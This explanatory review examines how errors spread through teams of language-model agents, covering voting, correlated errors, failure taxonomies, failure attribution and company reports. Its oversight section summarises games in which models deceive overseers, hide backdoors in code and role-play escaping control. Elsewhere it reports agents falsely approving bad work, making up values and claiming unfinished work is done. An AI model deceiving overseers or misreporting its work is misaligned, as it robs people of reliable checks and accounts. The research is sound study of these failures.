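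The researchers used these pairs to estimate how much of an error each agent takes in and how much it passes on. They then multiplied the estimates along each path through the team and added up the results. If a worker reproduces half of an error in its source, and the coordinator keeps 40 per cent of the error in the worker's report, the method predicts that a fifth of the original error reaches the briefing. The full version uses matrices instead of single numbers because one kind of error can turn into another, such as when a false fact leads an agent to invent a supporting detail.

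The predicted ranking of test conditions by how strongly they responded to errors had an average correlation of 0.84 with the observed ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. A regression that predicted the final effect directly reached 0.47. Both correlations are for changes in content, which do not always make the final answer wrong.

The method can also help researchers choose where to intervene. When Yu and colleagues gave retrieved evidence to the agent the method identified, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points and the team used 16 per cent more tokens. They compared this with a team that retrieved nothing, so some of the gain probably came from the evidence itself and would have appeared whichever agent received it.

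These experiments depend on scoring the agents' messages correctly. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a study in which three agents planned a journey with planted errors, such as the wrong destination. The model that scored the messages counted an agent's report of a teammate's error as the reporting agent's own error. This penalises agents for reporting errors, which is a reviewer's job. The runs that were supposed to have no planted errors also contained traces of them, since the booking agent's history still named the wrong airport.

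### When the coordinator is at fault

In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues never made the judge the faulty agent, so the hierarchical teams' small losses apply only to faults in agents below the judge. In a smaller test, they rewrote the instructions of agents that assign tasks to others, in one flat and one linear system.

| System | Programming success with a faulty worker | Programming success with a faulty task-giver |
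| :- | :- | :- |
| Camel | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| MetaGPT | 26.8% | 22.0% |

The direction of the differences fits the critics' prediction that a fault in the coordinator does more harm than the same fault in a worker. But each difference is only seven or eight of the 164 programming problems and could easily be due to chance. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the worker's role in Camel, where the assistant is meant to follow instructions and so rarely challenges a bad one.

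Other research mostly leaves this case out. Zhou and colleagues did not disturb the first message, which gives the team its task, because losing it can prevent the work from starting. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a working system in which one mechanism checks whether a worker has met its objective and another helps the worker recover. Its fault model covers only the worker and assumes both mechanisms are reliable.

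That assumption is reasonable if the checker is ordinary software that runs tests. It is much less safe for a language model that interprets an official's request and may give every worker the same faulty assignment, as with the missing railway.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can correct a worker's mistakes even when every worker is somewhat unreliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. An agent that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right would, on average, make its first mistake after about a thousand moves.

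The system has each agent make only one move. The agent receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. Because each agent starts fresh, its context never fills up with earlier moves.

Ordinary software then collects the votes. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, and requests more answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other. With *k* = 3, the first three answers settle the move if they are identical. If the first four answers are split three to one, the lead is only two, so the software requests another. The winning position goes to the next agent.

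If each answer is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right move wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of completing the puzzle without an error. The table applies the formula to agents that are wrong once in a thousand answers.

| Required lead *k* | Chance that a vote picks the wrong move | Chance of solving the puzzle without an error |
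| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | practically 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | about 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Longer tasks need a larger lead, but the lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. For example, if agents get one answer in a hundred wrong, a 95 per cent chance of success requires a lead of three votes for a thousand steps and four for a million. The longer task has a thousand times as many steps and costs about 1,300 times as much. The votes on each step can run in parallel, so voting doesn't have to slow the team down much.

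This works only if the parts are very small. Two agents that each make a thousand moves will rarely produce identical lists, so the software would have to collect a huge number of lists before any one got ahead. The formulas imply that giving each agent a thousand moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as giving each agent one move, at the same error rate of one in a hundred.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a required lead of three votes. Every move was right, but the errors in individual answers were not completely independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two answers were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding suspicious answers reduced this problem. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

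The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Every agent's instructions included the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. The disks' positions give the next agent everything it needs, and software can easily check whether two answers agree. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate cheaply before the full run. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether agents can follow instructions for a very long time.

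The briefing on bus fares has few such steps. Several agents could vote on whether a traffic count comes from a town that also raised its parking charges, but it would be harder for them to vote on what the official meant by her question. The agents could also agree perfectly while following a wrong strategy. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to have agents vote on how to divide a task as well, and report promising results on multiplying large numbers.

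### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to the office tasks of processing financial documents, routing customers' requests and analysing contracts. The researchers work at Lyzr, which sells agent software. In their system, five inexpensive models perform each small task, and software groups the answers by meaning and picks the largest group. If the vote is close, the system asks for more answers, up to thirteen. The researchers report an error rate of 5 per cent with one model, 0.11 per cent with five votes, and 3.4 errors per million with the additional votes, which is exactly the standard that manufacturers call Six Sigma.

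The figure for five votes agrees with a simple calculation. If errors are independent, at least three of five models are wrong 0.116 per cent of the time. The figure of 3.4 per million is much harder to confirm, because measuring such a low rate would require checking several million actions. The table of results lists only rates, not the number of actions they are based on. The system supposedly reached the same rate in all three kinds of work, although the share of close votes ranged from 8 to 14 per cent.

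Another problem is that the system asks for more votes only when the first five are close, so it accepts a wrong answer if four or five of them agree on it. With independent errors, four or five of the first five answers would be wrong about 30 times in a million. The system could therefore reach 3.4 errors per million only if wrong answers usually differ from each other.

Patel and colleagues also give an upper limit for the error rate when errors are correlated: (1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*p*. Here *p* is the error rate of one model, *P* is the rate after voting if errors are independent, and ρ is the correlation between models' errors. They estimate ρ at 0.08 for models from different families. With *p* at 5 per cent, the limit is then about 0.4 per cent, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate may be lower, but the formula does not guarantee a rate close to 3.4 per million. They claim that a correlation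 of up to about 0.99 would be tolerable, but solving their formula for thirteen votes gives a maximum of about 0.00005.

Voting probably reduces errors in such work, perhaps by a large factor. But Meyerson and colleagues tested their system on a million steps with known answers, and the most impressive figure from Patel and colleagues seems to have been calculated rather than measured.

### How often models make the same mistake

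Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards and counted the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. (This is a different group from the one that compared teams with single agents.)

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
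| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy raised this agreement by about 5.5 percentage points, while sharing a company raised it by 2.2. A builder who replaces one strong model with a competitor's may therefore reduce shared errors less than expected.

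Some of the agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. A wrong option can be especially tempting, and if the official answer is wrong, two models that agree on a different answer may both be right. The models tested are older than today's, but the pattern gives no reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes.

The effect on voting can be substantial. Suppose three models each get 10 per cent of questions wrong, independently of each other. Exactly two of them are wrong on 27 questions in a thousand, and they outvote the correct model only if they pick the same wrong answer. This happens on nine of those 27 questions at the chance rate of agreement on Helm, and on about 16 at the measured rate. The number is higher if the same questions are hard for all three models, as seems likely.

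Review is also weaker when the reviewer shares the worker's mistakes, as the earlier calculation suggested. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A weak coordinator that checks strong workers this way could make their work worse.

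### Overseers weaker than the agents they check

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and its opponent grows. In each of its four games, an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent that aims to deceive it or defeat its oversight. The study measured the models' general ability with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player whose Elo score in a game is 400 points higher than its opponent's should win ten times out of eleven.

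The researchers fitted lines to the results to show how skill at each game rises with general ability. They then used the lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent among the players | 13.5% |
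| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in Debate, so its result is less of an exception than it looks. The games also differ in how much each side gains from greater ability. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. This was mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked, although they were no better at concealing the faults that did.

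The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose ability translates directly into skill at the game, and neither side has an advantage when their abilities are equal. An overseer facing a gap of 400 points then succeeds 9 per cent of the time in one step, but only 6 per cent in two steps of 200. If the game instead gives the overseer an advantage of 800 points, one step succeeds 91 per cent of the time and two steps 94 per cent. Additional layers therefore help when checking is easier than deceiving, but can otherwise reduce the chance of success.

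These games are weak evidence about ordinary teams of agents. The opponents had instructions to deceive, whereas most workers' errors are accidental. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains, where real failures might depend on each other. Their measure of general ability came from a website where people vote for the answers they prefer. A model that role-plays an escape in a story also might not be able to carry one out. The ranking of the games is probably more useful than the percentages, because it suggests that how a reviewer checks the work matters, as well as the reviewer's ability.

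A weaker overseer can also benefit from asking questions. In an early experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided.

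## What execution logs show about failures

When researchers plant a fault in a team of agents, they know where it is. Agents also make mistakes on their own, and researchers have to find those by reading the logs of failed runs. With enough logs, they can see whether failures tend to begin with the workers or the coordinator, and whether there was a chance to catch them.

### Sorting failures into types

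*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy that many later studies use. It sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. To build it, annotators read 150 traces without fixed categories, wrote down what went wrong and grouped similar problems. Several of them then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions that had caused confusion.

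The researchers applied it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The frameworks include ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies by giving each agent a role, and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four specialised workers. A trace can receive several labels.

| Group | Share of recorded failures | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| System design | 44.2% | Asked for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, ChatDev wrote one that takes board coordinates |
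| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | An agent knew what kind of username a login required but did not tell its supervisor, who never asked, and the logins kept failing |
| Verification | 23.5% | A reviewer checked that a chess program compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess |

The name of the first group can be misleading, because the group includes failures that a better model might avoid without any change to the design, such as ignoring instructions or repeating finished steps. The 44.2 per cent is therefore not the share of failures that a better design would prevent.

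The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is high, though they had refined the definitions together. A language model that labelled traces with the same definitions agreed with people at 0.77. Other researchers have found such labels less reliable. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a kappa of 0.40 when they marked values that agents had made up. Two models that labelled failures for *BenchTrace* (2026) agreed on the failure mode at 0.23 to 0.64, depending on the task.

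Annotators can also overlook a failure. For *MASIF* (2026), a newer model labelled 1,828 traces, more than half of them from the MAST collection. Two people who checked 45 of these traces found 21 failures that the model had missed.

The list of 14 failure modes also reflects the teams it came from, which *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes as sharing an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of the modes, including the loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Teams whose agents keep separate contexts have other problems, such as an agent with a useful skill that no other agent discovers.

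### Whether better models would be enough

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the teams without changing the language model. In ChatDev, they rewrote the agents' roles so that only a superior could end a discussion, which raised success on a set of programming tasks from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. In a separate repair, they had the ChatDev agents repeat their work until the agent in charge confirmed that they had dealt with every review, and success rose to 40.6 per cent. Similar repairs to a team that solves school mathematics problems added at most about five percentage points.

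Both ChatDev repairs gave more control to the agent in charge, so their results are modest evidence for central approval. The percentages fit 8 successes in 32 tasks for the original team and 11 and 13 for the repaired versions, so the best version still failed more than half the tasks. Even if it solved the same eight tasks as the original team and five more, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

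Cemri and colleagues conjecture from such results that better models alone will not remove the failures in MAST. They compare agent teams with human organisations, where capable people also fail if the structure is bad. But the repairs show only that design matters for the models tested, and stronger models might hardly be affected by a design that severely impairs weaker ones.

Some failures depend on the model. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse's errors on a small model, Qwen 2.5 14B. AgentVerse is one of the hierarchical systems from the fault experiments. On three benchmarks, 22 to 57 per cent of the errors were answers in the wrong format. A stronger model would probably avoid most of these.

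Verification failures seem more persistent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to traces from three newer models and compared how often a check wrongly approved something in failed runs and in successful ones.

| Model | Failed runs with a wrong approval | Successful runs with a wrong approval |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

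This supports the conjecture in that newer models still approve bad work. However, the rates differ widely between models, so a better model may well help. The gap between failed and successful runs is also partly a matter of definition, because accepting a wrong final answer counts as a wrong approval.

A proper test would run both the old and the new model in the original team and in the repaired one. Suppose the old model solves 25 of 100 tasks in the original team and 40 in the repaired one. If the new model solves 90 in both, the better model made the repair unnecessary for those tasks. If it solves 60 in the original team and 85 in the repaired one, the team's design still matters. The test would need tasks hard enough that the new model doesn't solve nearly all of them in either team.

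The test should also count failures per run, because shares can mislead. If a new model reduces total failures from 300 to 30 and verification failures from 70 to 15, the share of verification failures rises from 23 to 50 per cent even though they have become much rarer.

### Tracing one failure to its source

A label such as "wrong approval" describes a failure but does not identify which agent caused it. Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused the failure. In this invented trace, a worker makes a mistake early, but the official sees it only in the coordinator's briefing.

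| Step | Agent | Action |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Coordinator | Assigns traffic to worker A and costs to worker B |
| 2 | Worker A | Reads an evaluation and notes the fall in Sunday traffic, 18 per cent, instead of the fall over the whole week, 8 per cent |
| 3 | Worker A | Reports that traffic fell by 18 per cent |
| 4 | Worker B | Correctly reports that the scheme costs two million a year |
| 5 | Coordinator | Accepts both reports without opening the sources |
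| 6 | Coordinator | Writes that free buses cut traffic by 18 per cent for two million a year |

An investigator starts with the wrong figure in step 6 and traces it back through the report in step 3 to the note in step 2. The evaluation that worker A read gives the weekly figure as 8 per cent, so the mistake began in the note. The investigator then checks whether correcting step 2 would have made the briefing correct. It would have, because the later steps only pass the figure on.

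*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's mistake at a given step as decisive if replacing that action with a correct one would turn the failed run into a success. When a run has several decisive mistakes, the researchers choose the earliest.

In the bus trace, correcting step 3, 5 or 6 would also have saved the briefing, so all of these mistakes are decisive, and the rule attributes the failure to worker A at step 2. The statistics therefore omit the coordinator's failure to check. A builder might still do better to fix step 5, because a coordinator that opens its sources would also catch other workers' mistakes.

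Another difficulty is that the definition allows the actions after the corrected step to be corrected too. Taken literally, this makes almost any mistake decisive, because a team that does everything right from then on will usually succeed. In practice, the annotators had to judge which mistakes were serious enough to cause the failure.

### How well a model can find the mistake

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. Of these runs, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled, each for a single question, and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

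The researchers then asked language models to do the same, using three methods. A model could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decide which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over tests where it was given the right answer to the team's question and tests where it wasn't.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, short runs | Step, Magentic-One |
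| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

The study's best methods identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5 per cent of the time and the step 14.2 per cent of the time, but no single method achieved both figures. The first came from reading the whole log and the second from reading one step at a time. Random guessing would find the step 11.6 per cent of the time on the same average, so the best method was barely better.

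Accuracy fell as logs grew longer and was close to zero for all the methods on runs of more than 90 steps. Builders may not need the exact step, and reading the whole log came within five steps of it in 43 per cent of the Magentic-One runs. Combining two methods, with a model first naming the agent and then searching only that agent's steps, raised exact accuracy on these runs to 12.3 per cent but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

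The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing worker as the most frequent source of decisive mistakes in Magentic-One, so a builder could reasonably improve that worker first. The finding does not show that the orchestrator was reliable, because the rule of choosing the earliest mistake does not count the orchestrator's later failures to catch it.

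### Newer methods on the same runs

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate method on the same 184 runs. A model first lists everything in the trace that looks slightly wrong, then draws a graph of which steps led to which others. An arrow connects one step to a later one only if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model then uses the graph to propose a decisive mistake.

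A second stage checks the proposal against neighbouring steps. A model writes a corrected version of the trace and predicts how the run would end if only the first step were corrected, then the first two, and so on. Software scores how close each predicted result comes to the right answer. The steps whose correction improves the score become candidates, and a model makes the final choice. The table gives step accuracy, averaged over six models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

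| Method | Short runs | Magentic-One |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Whole log at once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| One step at a time | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ECHO, the best earlier method | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

DCFA is clearly ahead on the short runs, but on Magentic-One its lead over ECHO is only about two of the 58 runs. Part of the progress since 2025 comes from better models, as the accuracy of reading one step at a time on the Magentic-One runs rose from 7.9 per cent with GPT-4o to 13.5 per cent. The paper gives no accuracy for naming the agent at fault.

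DCFA takes about 300 seconds per trace, compared with 61 for reading one step at a time, but it is still much faster than an expert. It needs the correct answer to the team's question, so it is a tool for development and not for the official, who has no correct briefing to give it.

A more fundamental weakness is that the corrections are only imagined. In one Magentic-One run, the team had to find a character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The worker that browses the web returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and another worker made up a solution at step 12. DCFA attributes the failure to step 12 because the imagined corrections of the earlier steps did not fully fix the run. Only a rerun could show whether that worker would have solved the problem if it had received complete definitions.

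Labellers do not always agree, which limits what any of these accuracy figures can mean. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another set of failed runs, annotators working separately reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. When three strong models labelled 1,496 failures for *ReCast* (2026), all the valid answers named the same step in 766 cases, and 384 cases needed a human decision. A method that disagrees with a label may sometimes have found an equally good explanation.

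### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Attribution is meant to identify one decisive mistake, but a team can also fail because no agent corrects an ordinary one. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. The agents ran on open models of various sizes, up to GPT-OSS-120B, and either wrote programs or answered questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics.

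The researchers sorted the failures into reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. In 94.9 per cent of the failed debates, there was a recovery failure, meaning that agents had a correction or a better answer available and did not use it. Consensus failures, such as agreeing before anyone had checked the evidence, occurred in 83.4 per cent.

Language models assigned most of the labels, and people checked them on 200 failed debates. When three annotators first described the problems in their own words, 93.4 per cent of those problems fitted one of the detailed labels. The models' labels also agreed well with the final human labels.

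For comparison, Pitre and colleagues examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of them. The comparison leaves out programming, so its figures differ from those for all failed debates.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
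| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, which suggests that successful teams made similar mistakes and then corrected them. However, the contrast may be exaggerated, because the model that labelled successful debates was not given their outcomes, whereas the summaries of failed debates described the failure. A missed chance to correct an answer is easier to spot when the answer is known to be wrong.

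The agents' answers show the same pattern without any labels. Most agents started with a wrong answer in 61 per cent of debates, and only a third of these groups recovered. When most agents started with the right answer, about nine in ten groups kept it. A correct minority was more than twice as likely to lose the argument as to win it.

Putting one agent in charge made groups switch back and forth between answers less often, but did not reduce failures overall. Increasing the team from three agents to seven also made no significant difference. Access to documents, however, cut the failure rate on two sets of factual questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. A coordinator that only runs the discussion seems to add little if it has no evidence that the others lack.

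Pitre and colleagues also tried to use changes and disagreements in the agents' answers to predict failures one round before they began. For premature agreement, their model classified 66 per cent of debates correctly, compared with 56 per cent for a system that never gives a warning. A simple rule caught nearly all the cases, but only because it warned about nearly every debate. Neither method is reliable enough for the official to leave a team unattended.

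### Comparing repeated runs

A team can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so a failure seen in a single trace may be unusual. In *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) present a tool for comparing repeated runs of centrally coordinated teams. They designed it with five developers, who wanted to see where the runs diverged before reading the details.

The tool divides a task into pieces of information the team must obtain, called information nodes. For the bus briefing, these might be the traffic count, the passenger survey and the cost. The tool can align different runs even when they reach the same node in different ways, such as by reading a website or writing a program.

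To suggest nodes, the software converts each of the coordinator's messages into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A large change between consecutive messages is a sign that the team has moved on to something new. A language model then describes each stretch of messages between these changes, and the developer edits the list of suggested nodes. The software shows which runs reached each node, with links to the agents' actions and the original log.

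In the study's main example, one of the five developers examined five runs of Magentic-One on the same task. The agents had to read an investor's holdings from files, look up prices and exchange rates, and write a program that lists what to buy and sell. All five runs failed, but at different stages. In some, the agents could not find a file. In others, they kept searching websites without reaching the prices or producing an error message. In the runs that got further, the orchestrator switched to having an agent write a program to fetch the prices.

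A developer who had read only one of these traces might have fixed the file search but not the orchestrator's slow change of strategy. The example does not measure how much time the tool saves, and the developer in it had helped design the tool. The tool builds nodes from the coordinator's messages, so if a worker leaves the footnote about parking charges out of its summary, no node will represent it. The developer then has to find it in the original log.

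### What the traces leave out

None of these collections can show how often teams fail in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues kept only failed runs, and most of the tasks come from benchmarks. Cemri and colleagues left out closed systems that do not provide traces, which excludes some commercial products. If half of a team's recorded failures involve a poor check, poor checks might still spoil one briefing in three or only one in a thousand.

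A trace cannot prove what caused a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the same record may support several explanations. Successful runs contain errors too, so finding a mistake in a failed run does not show that the mistake caused the failure. To test that, the evaluator has to correct the suspected step, run the team again from there and see whether the result changes.

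One rerun is rarely enough, because agents do not act the same way every time. Suppose the bus team, restarted from step 2 without any correction, would produce a correct briefing four times in ten. A single success after a correction would then be weak evidence that the correction helped. The evaluator would have to run both versions, perhaps twenty times each, and compare the success rates. An exact rerun may be impossible if a website has changed or an agent has already sent an e-mail.

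A log may lack information needed to explain a failure. The annotators of Who&When had to visit websites themselves to decide whether a browsing agent had missed a fact, because the log did not settle whether the fact was there. The reasoning of many models is also hidden, and an agent's written explanation may not match what it does, which is one of the failure modes in MAST. The bus team's trace shows that worker A wrote down the Sunday figure, but not whether the worker misread the table or read it correctly and thought the official wanted Sundays.

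## Reports from systems in use

Companies that run teams of agents have published accounts of how they built them and what went wrong. Some describe hundreds of agents working for days on one project, far more agents than the controlled experiments used. But most of the writers work for companies that sell these systems, and they choose which projects to describe. They also rarely compare the team with a single agent given the same budget. Their accounts of failures deserve more trust than their success figures, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

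### A team that searches in parallel

The research system that Anthropic described in June 2025 answered questions by searching the web and the user's own documents. The coordinator first made a plan and saved it outside its context window, because the system cut off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, which could have included the plan. It then created workers, typically three to five at a time, and gave each one part of the question.

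When the workers have finished searching, the coordinator combines their findings and decides whether to send out more workers. Once it has enough information, a separate agent matches the claims in the report with their sources. In the bus example, this agent could find the page that gives the eight per cent fall in traffic. Its task is to find sources for what the briefing contains, so it would probably not look for the footnote that the briefing leaves out.

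Anthropic also suggests letting workers save code, tables or full reports as files and send the coordinator only a reference. The coordinator then has less to read, and a worker's text can reach the user without passing through another summary.

### What the gain of 90 per cent measures

On an internal Anthropic test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as coordinator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent using Opus 4. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic does not give the two scores, so it could be a rise from 20 to 38 per cent or from 50 to 95 per cent.

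In one example, a user asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. A team of agents divided the question among its workers and found the answer, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This question was unusually easy to divide because each company's board could be looked up separately.

The gain can't be credited to coordination alone, because the team probably used much more computation. According to Anthropic, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams use about fifteen times as many as a chat, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Kim and colleagues report a similar ratio for centralised teams. In several comparisons with matched budgets, such gains shrank or disappeared.

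Anthropic concludes from its own analysis that teams of agents work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 per cent.

This is still a reason to use a team if a single agent cannot use that many tokens well. Each new worker starts with an empty context window, whereas a single agent's window eventually fills up. The argument is weaker now than in 2025 because Claude models have larger context windows. A better model may also be a cheaper solution. Anthropic found that switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

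The 80 per cent figure is also only a correlation. An agent that gives up early uses few tokens and fails, but a larger allowance might not have kept it going. To measure what the coordinator adds, Anthropic would have to compare the team with a single agent and with independent workers, all with the same budget.

### Assignments, effort and waiting

Early versions of the system created as many as 50 workers for a simple question. Workers kept searching for sources that didn't exist and distracted each other with updates. The coordinator's assignments were also too short. When it told workers simply to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car industry chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

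Anthropic responded by changing the coordinator's instructions. Every assignment now had to include an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The instructions also set the amount of effort for each kind of question:

| Kind of question | Agents | Tool calls |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 workers | 10 to 15 for each worker |
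| Complex research | More than 10 workers | No figure given |

Under these rules, a comparison can take up to 60 calls and a simple factual question up to 10. The coordinator still has to recognise which kind of question it has received. It might treat the official's request as a simple factual question ("do free buses get people out of their cars?"), and one agent would then answer it with a few searches.

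Anthropic also found that small changes to the coordinator's instructions could change the workers' behaviour unpredictably. Adjusting the coordinator may therefore not give builders precise control over the whole team.

The developers first tested such changes on only about 20 questions, which was enough because the early effects were large. If a change raises success from 30 to 80 per cent, the team solves 16 of the 20 questions instead of 6, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand. Later improvements are usually smaller, so detecting them takes many more questions.

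A language model graded the reports for accuracy, citations, completeness, the quality of the sources and sensible use of tools. The developers tried several judges for the different criteria, but a single judge with one set of instructions was more consistent and agreed better with people. Human testers found that the agents tended to choose websites designed to rank high in search results over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic papers. The automated tests had missed this problem.

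Anthropic reports that working in parallel cut its agent team's research time by up to 90 per cent for complex questions. This figure combines the effects of running the workers at the same time and having each worker use several tools at once. A single agent could also have used several tools at once.

The coordinator in Anthropic's research system waited for every worker in a batch, so one slow search could delay the entire answer. Anthropic expected to let workers run without this wait once the benefits justified the added difficulty of combining results and handling errors. Some of its later products, such as Claude Code's agent teams, work more like this, but they are separate from the research system and the 2025 figures do not apply to them.

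### When agents change the same program

Worker agents doing research only read, so they do not change the material other workers use. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, by the research institute Epoch AI, contrasts them with coding agents, whose changes to a shared program can conflict. For example, a coding agent that renames part of a program can break everything another agent is writing.

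Walden Yan (2025) argued against teams for this reason in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, published one day before Anthropic's account. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his example, a coordinator splits the task of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird between two workers. One misunderstands its part and draws a background in the style of Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The coordinator then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

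Sending the original request to both workers would help only a little, because the user may have explained things earlier in the conversation, as the official did with the railway, and the coordinator may have learned something from its own searches. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full trace. But agents also make decisions as they work that nobody wrote down in advance, so two workers with the same history can still choose different visual styles if neither can see what the other is doing. Parallel workers may also write the same code twice or rely on different software interfaces, according to an account of Cognition's position on jxnl.co (2025).

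Yan's remedy is a single agent with one continuous history. If the history becomes too long, another model compresses it into the main events and decisions, which he admits is hard to do well. He did not test this approach against a team, and his game example is invented. His one case from practice is from 2024, when many coding tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model carry it out. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions, and developers later mostly let one model do both.

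### From equals to planners

Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran into similar problems when it set many agents to build a web browser from scratch, an experiment Fortune (2026) covered in January. A single agent had lost track of the work and repeatedly declared it finished. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin describes how his team at Cursor next tried giving many agents equal status. The agents used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks.

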